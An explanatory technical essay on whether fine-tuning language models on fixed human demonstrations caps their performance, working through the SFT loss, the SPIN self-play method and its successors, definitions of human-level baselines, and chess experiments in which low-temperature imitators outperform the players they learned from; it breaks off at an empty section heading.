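# Fixed human data as a ceiling on fine-tuned language models, and ways past it

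## How do language models learn from human examples?

A language model fine-tuned on a fixed set of human answers learns to reproduce those answers, and nothing in that training favours better ones, so the data seems to put a ceiling on the model's performance. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion about their own method, SPIN. They proposed a target that changes during training as the way past the ceiling, perhaps to superhuman level. Whether they are right depends on what the method trains the model to match and on what counts as human performance.

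A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and it replies by drawing one answer at random according to those probabilities. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

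$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Developers usually start with pretraining, adjusting a model's parameters until it predicts text well across a very large corpus, most of it written by people. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one remedy. Developers collect prompts with example answers, called demonstrations, and train the model further to make the demonstrations more probable. The model before this step is called the base model.

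In the classic case of human demonstrations, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write the kind of answers they wanted from GPT-3, the company's large model at the time. The contractors answered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these answers was the first step in making InstructGPT.

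Many later datasets rely less on human-written answers. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) defines SFT to allow example answers from either human annotators or a stronger model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applied studies from 2023 to 2025 and found growing use of answers generated with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The training procedure is the same whether the answers come from people or models. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the limits of SFT depend on which answers the model imitates and how they were produced, and that imitation is not in itself a weakness.

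### The loss and where it is lowest

SFT works by lowering a number, the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ is the share of demonstrators who give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a demonstrator's answer, averaged over the data. It is low when the model gives the demonstrators' answers high probability. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining uses the same loss on different text, with an empty prompt.

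A short rearrangement shows where the minimum lies. For a single prompt, add and subtract the logarithm of $p_{\text{data}}$ inside the sum:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y)\log p_\theta(y) = -\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y)\log p_{\text{data}}(y) + \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

$$= H(p_{\text{data}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_{\text{data}})$ measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's distribution towards $p_{\text{data}}$, and the loss reaches its minimum when they match. This makes $p_{\text{data}}$ the target distribution of SFT. The target is fixed because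 the developers finish the dataset before training and do not change it afterwards.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and 70% of the demonstrators write "Canberra" while 30% write "Sydney". The table gives the loss, in natural logarithms, for four models that differ only in how often they answer "Canberra".

| Model's probability of "Canberra" | Loss | KL part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
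| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The model that is right 99% of the time has more than twice the loss of the model that matches the demonstrators' error rate. The loss does not depend on which city is actually the capital. A model that never answered "Sydney" would have an infinite loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A proposition in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states the general result that the KL divergence in this direction grows without bound as the model's probability for any group of answers found in the data shrinks to zero. SFT therefore penalises a model heavily for dropping a minority answer, even a wrong one.

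A single demonstration pushes the model toward its own tokens much more strongly than the 70/30 split suggests. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at each step as a probability of 1 on the token the demonstrator wrote and 0 on every other token. The split appears only because demonstrators disagree and the loss averages over their examples.

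The derivation identifies the minimum of the objective, but real training does not land exactly on it. Most datasets hold only one or a few answers for each prompt, and a model that matched them perfectly would have memorised them. It is more useful to think of the dataset as a sample from an unknown "teacher" distribution, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) does, and of SFT as a search for the closest match to that teacher among the distributions the model can represent. The loss is also an imperfect guide to quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes still raised human ratings of the model's answers.

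### Scoring answers instead of copying them

Deliberately improving on the demonstrations requires a measure of how good an answer is. A reward is a number that scores an answer and that training is meant to increase. In the example, a natural reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", so a model at the SFT minimum has an average reward of 0.7.

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right. It may be a program that runs tests, a proof checker, a person or another model, and its verdict often serves as the reward. Human verifiers do not always agree. When the InstructGPT contractors compared answers, two contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time.

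In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples answers, a verifier or another source of reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Song and colleagues show that when rewards are 0 or 1, RL also amounts to fitting a target distribution, that of the model's own successful answers. This target shifts during training because each update changes which successful answers the model is likely to produce.

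Sampling settings also affect a model's score, without any further training. One such setting, temperature, controls how strongly sampling favours the model's most probable answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a lower temperature $T$, the usual rule raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If each city's name is a single token, the model that answers "Canberra" 70% of the time at temperature 1 does so 84% of the time at 0.5 and almost 99% of the time at 0.2. If most demonstrators had written "Sydney", lowering the temperature would have made that error more frequent.

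Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems with unit tests as the verifier. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate the figure, the researchers drew $n = 200$ programs per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

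$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs chosen at random from the 200 are all incorrect. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.8 for k = 100, because a hundred attempts help only if they differ.

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Codex-S, a version with extra fine-tuning, produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead submitted the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, without consulting the tests, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

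### Four meanings of "human level"

A ceiling at "human level" can sit at very different heights, and the lowest of them is the level of the average demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$ who each answer a random, equal share of the prompts. A perfect imitator of the pooled data then has the distribution

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

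Expected reward averages in the same way, so an imitator at the SFT minimum scores exactly the mean of the demonstrators' scores. That mean need not be the average person's score. OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, and a dataset of expert solutions would set a much higher average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage of that sample it outperforms.

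The best single demonstrator, meaning the person with the highest overall score, is a more demanding standard. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" only for a model that exceeds it. Burnell and colleagues consider asking a system to match the highest scorer in their sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and they use the 99th percentile as a somewhat weaker standard.

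One can also combine the demonstrators by taking the best answer that any of them gave to each question. The combined result can be better than any individual's, and the gap can be wide. One example comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 400 puzzles of ARC's public evaluation set to 946 people recruited online. About ten people tried each puzzle, with three attempts each. The average success rate was 64.2%, but at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The second figure, listed under "best" in the results table, is pooled across participants and is not the top individual score, since each person received only five puzzles.

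Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that two people who tested a different set of ARC puzzles, the private one, individually scored 97% and 98%. A strong individual may therefore do nearly as well as a crowd of ordinary solvers combined, although the two studies used different puzzles and people.

The combined standard resembles pass@k with people in place of samples. It rises as more people try, and using it to answer a new question requires a verifier that can pick out the right attempt. Several published baselines also use this standard. In ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original puzzles, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, but Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had ten people try each of its interactive games and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed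 it. Its description of the games as 100% solvable by humans is therefore true of people collectively, and partly a result of this selection. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. A model could score higher overall than each of those experts and still fall below that baseline.

People can also recognise good answers that none of them could produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied tasks of this kind, such as controlling a robot with so many joints and such an unfamiliar shape that a person would struggle to demonstrate the right movements. They showed human judges pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the choices, and used reinforcement learning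 to train the controller to increase that reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. On such tasks, human level can mean the best performance that people would recognise as good. Demonstrations can't measure this level, because nobody could have supplied the best one.

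## Why would a fixed human target cap a fine-tuned model?

Chen and colleagues designed SPIN to keep improving a model with the same set of demonstrations after further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them had stopped helping. Their argument for a ceiling relies on a proof about where SPIN's training can stop, so it depends on the details of the method.

### How SPIN works

The name is short for self-play fine-tuning. Self-play is training in which a model learns from playing against, or setting tasks for, copies of itself. SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through SFT and repeats three steps:

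1. The current model answers the prompts in the SFT dataset. Each prompt now has two answers, the demonstration $y$ and the model's own answer $y'$.
2. Training adjusts a copy of the model so that it favours the demonstrations over the model's own answers.
3. The adjusted copy takes the old model's place, and the next round begins.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game. The new model has to distinguish demonstrations from the old model's answers, and the old model has to produce answers that pass for demonstrations. The rules of Go determine the winner in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that partly inspired SPIN, but in SPIN the demonstration always wins, regardless of its quality.

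The loss for one round is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta, \theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the old model's parameters and $\theta$ for the new one's. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the demonstration has become since the last round, and the second measures the same for the model's own answer. The loss falls as the first pulls ahead of the second. The number $\lambda$ controls the size of the step: the larger it is, the less the model changes in a round.

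One loss can cover both players because the second player's best move has a simple formula. Suppose a scoring function $f$ gives high values to answers that look like demonstrations. The next model should produce answers that score well under $f$ without moving far from the old model, with $\lambda$ setting the price of each unit of KL divergence between them. The best such model is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(f(x, y)/\lambda\big)$$

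Solving for $f$ gives $\lambda \log(\hat p / p_{\theta_t})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in the loss. The scoring function therefore compares the new model with the old, and training it produces the next model directly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a loss of the same form, but it needs pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked the better one. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the better answer, so it doesn't need these marks.

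### Where the training stops

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. If the current model already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, no other model has a lower loss, and the next round leaves it unchanged. If the current model does not match, some other model has a lower loss for a suitable $\lambda$, so training can continue.

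The proof of the first half uses symmetry. When the model matches the data, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, and swapping them leaves the expected loss unchanged. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average over the two orders is at least $\ell(0) = \log 2$, which is the loss of the model that stays put. For the second half, Chen and colleagues consider a jump straight to $p_{\text{data}}$. When $\lambda$ is small, the jump lowers the loss by about

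$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\theta_t}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_t} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})\Big]$$

which is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

Theorem 5.4 gives the path as well as the destination. If each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, and the model can represent the result, then

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

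Fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that the model gives less often than the demonstrators do, and lowers the probability of answers it gives more often. The formula does not depend on which answers are correct.

Suppose a question has two answers and the demonstrators favour the right one by 4 to 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the formula sets the model's new odds to $\sqrt{4 \times \text{old odds}}$. The table shows two models, one that starts at even odds and one that starts with better odds than the data.

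| Round | Odds, first model | Accuracy | Odds, second model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50.0% | 9 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 6 | 85.7% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 73.9% | 4.90 | 83.0% |
| 3 | 3.36 | 77.1% | 4.43 | 81.6% |
| 4 | 3.67 | 78.6% | 4.21 | 80.8% |
| Limit | 4 | 80% | 4 | 80% |

The first model approaches 80% and never passes it. The second gets worse every round, because SPIN treats its extra right answers as a departure from the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. When $\lambda$ is at least 1, the KL divergence from the data to the model falls after each round to at most $1 - 1/\lambda$ times its previous value, so at $\lambda = 2$ it at least halves.

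Under the exact formula, the model reaches the data distribution in a single round when $\lambda = 1$. Below 1 it overshoots, and below 0.5 each overshoot is larger than the last. At 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their experiment, the formula would move the first model from even odds to more than a million to one, then even further in the opposite direction. Real training makes many small adjustments and does not reach the exact minimum, so swings this large did not occur. Still, the theorems limit only where training can settle, so they do not rule out a model that passes through a better distribution on the way, or one whose developers stop training there.

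### What the SPIN experiment measured

Chen and colleagues began with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B that the company Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chat dialogues. They sampled 50,000 of the prompts and ran four rounds. Their main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics and resistance to popular falsehoods. They also used MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10.

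| Model | Leaderboard average | Gain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | |

Most of the improvement came from two tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76% to 38.97%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. These results are old and come from a small model. Qwen3-4B, which is newer and even smaller, scored 84.91% on GSM8K before any such training, in tests by Li and colleagues.

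One more pass of ordinary SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23. SPIN used the same target and did much better, so the target's ceiling cannot explain why SFT had stopped at 58. DPO, starting from the same model and using about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, reached 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. Applying DPO to the final SPIN model raised the average further, to 64.05.

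SPIN has not always outperformed SFT. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and a version of Mistral-7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples, starting both methods from the same base model. After three rounds, SPIN's average score on four tests was within 0.2 points of SFT's for all three models.

Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. That fits the theory, but they had also slowed the training. They cut the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds, and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the final round. Gains would probably have shrunk under those settings even if the model were still far from the target.

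A larger problem with the experiment as a test of a human ceiling is that language models wrote the demonstrations. The paper calls them human, but it also notes that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models, the kind behind ChatGPT at the time. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel, and the demonstration begins with a chatbot's disclaimer about having no access to current data. The SFT model invented precise percentages, but after SPIN training it opened with a similar disclaimer. Because the 7-billion-parameter model was learning to imitate a stronger model, its scores don't show whether human answers would have held it back.

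### The ceiling argument and its conditions

In their closing discussion, Chen and colleagues write that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM". Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Training settles only where the model's distribution equals the target distribution.
2. The target stays the same throughout training.
3. People wrote the answers that define the target.
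4. A model with the same distribution as those people scores no higher than they do.

A fully trained model therefore cannot exceed human level. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes SPIN as using self-generated data "to recover a demonstration-level policy", where a policy is a model's distribution over answers.

The fourth premise is nearly a tautology, since equal distributions have equal average rewards. Any way around the conclusion has to come from examining when the premises hold.

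The theorems assume unlimited data. They average over every answer the demonstrators might give, whereas a real dataset covers a limited number of prompts. On a prompt outside the dataset, the model's answer depends on how it generalises, which draws on everything it learned in pretraining. The 12-point rise on GSM8K after training on general chat is easier to explain as ability the model already had than as arithmetic copied from the dialogues. Limited data can also leave a model well short of its target. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), SFT on 50,000 UltraChat examples averaged 40.65 over ten tests, and SFT on 200,000 averaged 42.01. A plateau in a real training run is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached the ceiling in the theorem.

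The proofs also assume that the model can fit the data exactly. Li and colleagues rely on a similar assumption and warn that it may fail in practice. If the assumption fails, the theorem gives no bound in either direction, because the closest distribution the model can represent may lack some of the demonstrators' skills or some of their bad habits.

The 80% cap applies to answers sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, which favours the majority answer, the same model is right 94% of the time. The leaderboard's scoring has a similar effect. Four of its six tests are multiple-choice and count an answer as correct if the right option receives the highest probability, in two cases after an adjustment for length. A model scores the same on such a question whether it gives the right option 51%, 80% or 99% of the probability, so most of the leaderboard does not measure the quantity that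 the theorem caps.

The last condition is that performance means average reward. If a few demonstrators did very well, the mean score can be higher than most demonstrators' own scores. The cap also changes if the model may try more than once. Two independent attempts by the 80% model include a right answer 96% of the time, which is well above the average demonstrator but no better than two demonstrators picked at random.

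If all four conditions hold, the argument is valid, and the ceiling is the average score of the people who wrote the data, on prompts like those they answered. That average is the lowest of the standards usually called "human level".

### A fixed target need not be human

The third premise determines where the ceiling is, but a ceiling exists without it. Whoever writes the answers, the cap is their average reward:

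$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

If a stronger model writes the demonstrations and is right 99% of the time, the cap is 99%. Developers can also raise the cap by editing the dataset before training. Deleting every wrong answer in the 4-to-1 example would leave a fixed, human-written target that is always right. Developers would need a verifier to find the wrong answers, and deleting them cannot supply a right answer to a question that every demonstrator got wrong.

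A fixed target can also hold models back as they improve. Li and colleagues point out that for some prompts the demonstration may be no better than the model's own answer, or may be worse. When it is worse, SPIN trains the model away from the better answer, as it did with the second model in the table of odds.

Chen and colleagues suggest changing the target to get past the ceiling, but leave the method to future work. A changing target helps only when each version contains information about which answers are better. Suppose each round used the model's own latest answers, unselected, as the new demonstrations. The target would change whenever the model did, but the ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$ in Theorem 5.4 would always be 1, so the update would do nothing. (With a limited sample of answers, the model would drift at random.) If a verifier first removed the wrong answers, it would supply the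 missing information, and the same procedure would improve the model. Wang and colleagues also propose targets that change over time, but because the answers an application needs may shift after its developers have collected the data. Following such a shift keeps a model up to date but doesn't necessarily make it more capable.

### What SPIN's successors changed

Researchers who built on SPIN in 2025 and 2026 mostly tried to make it more stable or more efficient, and they kept a fixed set of reference answers.

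Two related papers attribute SPIN's instability to its use of the gap between two answers. When the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two logarithms in the loss cancel, so the loss for that pair is $\log 2$ whatever the parameters are, and the model learns nothing from it. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparison with a separate judgement of each answer as real or generated. It proves that training converges stably to the best solution, which is still $p_{\text{data}}$, so the new loss does not raise the ceiling.

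The triplet method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer to each prompt, written by the initial model. Training favours the demonstration over the current model's answer and, from the second round on, also favours the current answer over the initial one. The second comparison still provides a signal when the signal from the first has nearly vanished. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SPIN's average score reached 41.14 in the third round and fell to 40.62 by the fifth, while T-SPIN's rose to 43.47. T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations did better than SFT with 200,000.

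T-SPIN also drops the old model's probabilities from the loss. Wang and colleagues had found that SPIN could raise a demonstration's probability relative to the old model and still leave it less probable than the generated answer. Without the old model's probabilities, Theorem 5.4 no longer applies. Repeating its algebra for T-SPIN's first round, with the settings used in the experiments, gives $p_{t+1} \propto p_{\text{data}}/p_t$. In the 4-to-1 example, the only odds this update leaves unchanged are 2 to 1, which is less accurate than the data. In later rounds, the comparison with the initial model's answers changes the odds again, but it rewards answers for differing from the initial model's, whether or not they are right. The demonstrations stay fixed, which the paper lists as a limitation.

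*DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu) is a variant for longer texts such as summaries, where much of a model's answer may already agree with the reference. It masks the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and trains on what remains. A second loss rewards the model for giving each word of the reference a high probability somewhere in its answer. The paper tests the method on five summarisation datasets using ROUGE-1, which measures the words a summary shares with the reference. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 44.00 after SFT to 47.29, 48.35, 48.60 and 48.74 over four rounds. From the same starting point, SPIN peaked at 46.14 and then fell to 44.86.

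Liao and colleagues describe this as breaking the performance ceiling of continued SFT, and a second pass of SFT did lower the score to 43.71. That ceiling is different from the one set by the human references. Under their convergence theorem, training stops when the unmasked parts of the model's answers have the same distribution as those of the references. Even if a model surpassed the references, ROUGE would not show it, because a better summary with different wording would lose points.

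*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints from earlier rounds as its source of novelty. The current model trains against the answers of up to three past versions, with extra weight on demonstrations that have become less probable. This weighting ties the model more closely to the original answers.

*FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) adds an outside check on answers when training a model to write spreadsheet formulas. Many formulas have correct alternatives. For example, SUM(A1:A5) gives the same result as A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Ordinary SPIN penalises whichever version is not in the dataset for that prompt, and may reward the same version on another prompt. *FormulaSPIN* therefore runs both the model's formula and the reference. A formula with a different result receives the full penalty, and one with the same result but another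 form receives at most a quarter of it. Training excludes formulas that fail to run or that match the reference exactly. The finished system produced the right result for 87.1% of the test questions, 6 points more than SFT. Xie argues that the best solution is still the data distribution, redefined to account for the check. The check tests only whether a formula's result agrees with the reference's, so if the reference is wrong, a correct formula receives the full penalty.

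## Can a model that only imitates people outperform each of them?

The ceiling in the SPIN argument is the average score of the people who wrote the data, and some of those people score above it. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform the best of them, which they call transcendence. They used no reward or changing target, only a different way of sampling answers from the trained model.

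### The limit at temperature 1

Let $R(f)$ be the average reward of an answerer $f$ on a set of test prompts, and let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest possible loss on the pooled answers of the demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Transcendence then means

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The comparison uses total scores, so a model can transcend a group and still lose to some of its members on particular questions.

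Proposition 1 in the paper states that this never happens at temperature 1. With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, $\hat f$ is a perfect imitator of the pooled answers, so it scores the mean of the demonstrators' scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The average of the demonstrators' scores cannot exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest only if all the demonstrators score the same. The proof assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given prompt.

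### Low temperature as a majority vote

Near temperature zero, a model almost always gives its most probable answer. For a perfect imitator, that is the answer the demonstrators gave most often, so sampling at a low temperature is like having the demonstrators vote on each prompt. By Proposition 2, the most probable answers score higher than the best demonstrator if and only if the answers sampled at every temperature below some threshold do too.

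Suppose demonstrators find the right move in a chess position 40% of the time. In the first case, they play each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. In the second, they play the same wrong move 60% of the time. The table shows how often a perfect imitator plays the right move in each case.

| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
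| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the limit, only the ranking of the moves matters, so the right move could win with a 15% share as long as no wrong move has a larger one.

Whether the scattered case counts as transcendence depends on who makes the errors. If every player finds the right move 40% of the time, the low-temperature model beats them all. If 40% of the players always find the right move, those players score 100%, so the model can only tie with them.

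Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is enough for a model trained on data from a single expert who makes random slips to outperform that expert. If the expert picks one of ten answers at random 90% of the time and otherwise gives the right one, the right answer comes up 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9%. The most probable answer, which a low temperature favors, is therefore always right.

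They prove the same for a group of experts who know different things. For example, ten specialists might each always be right in one field and guess at random among ten answers in the other nine. On a test that covers the fields equally, each scores 19%. When their answers to any question are pooled, the right answer makes up 19% of the total and each wrong one 9%, so a low-temperature imitator scores 100%.

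This result depends heavily on the assumption that people guess evenly among the possible answers when they don't know the right one. If the nine non-specialists shared a misconception, their wrong answer would make up 90% of the pooled data, and lowering the temperature would remove the specialist's knowledge from the model's answers.

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 has a similar condition. It states that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters join, provided that each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts by language models at competition mathematics, uses a standard correction for errors with an average correlation of $\rho$:

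$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more votes can never raise this above $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter when voters make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. These voters were models, and people's errors may overlap more or less.

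### The chess experiment

Chess suits a test of transcendence because players have ratings. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a model with 50 million parameters on each. The models learned to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time. The records included results, but not board positions, the rules or judgments of which moves were good.

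The researchers rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish at three reduced skill levels, 100 games per level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At temperature 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1000 finished about 500 points above its cap, and under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead over an opponent is expected to score about 95%. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap.

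To find the source of the improvement, the researchers then analyzed 100 games that the 1000 model played against Stockfish's level 1. For each move at temperature 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. In some positions the chance of winning rose by more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the low temperature helps most at a few critical moments. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose a queen, but different players make mistakes in different positions, so the most common move is seldom the blunder.

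An older set of chess networks, Maia, appears to show the same effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine networks trained to predict human moves, each on 12 million games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the network trained on players rated around 1100 was itself rated 1487 in fast games on Lichess.

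Besides fewer blunders, time pressure may explain part of the gap, since human ratings include games that people played badly because they were short of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that an imitator with no information about the clock plays too strongly under time pressure, when people play worst. The rule about illegal moves could also exaggerate the benefit of a low temperature, since a model that samples more randomly is likely to make more illegal moves.

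The models in this experiment also chose one character at a time, so each vote was on the next character rather than the whole move. Suppose 40% of players move the queen to one square, and 60% move a knight, split evenly between three squares. The queen move is the most common, but "N" is the most common first letter, so a model near temperature zero plays a knight move that only 20% of players chose. The difference is even greater for long written answers, since two people rarely write the same answer.

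Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. For positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million-game sample from each set, they measured how much the players' moves varied, on a scale from 0 if everyone plays the same move to 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Variation was highest in the set capped at 1000 and lowest in the set capped at 1500. They interpret this to mean that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

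This explanation is plausible, but the chess data support it only weakly. Skill rises as diversity falls across the three sets, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The measure also doesn't account for whether a move is good, so a position where 40% of players make the same blunder can score as high as one where 40% find the best move. Since the first two models reached about the same rating from different data, a rating of 1500 may be close to the limit for a model of this size that is not given the board position.

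A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of diversity. Five artificial labellers sorted random points into ten classes, each using the true rule plus random errors of an adjustable size. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the labellers differed enough and the temperature was low. The paper also reports that lower temperatures raised the scores of several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. This shows that removing noise helps, but it does not test transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training text.

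### Specialists and questions nobody can answer

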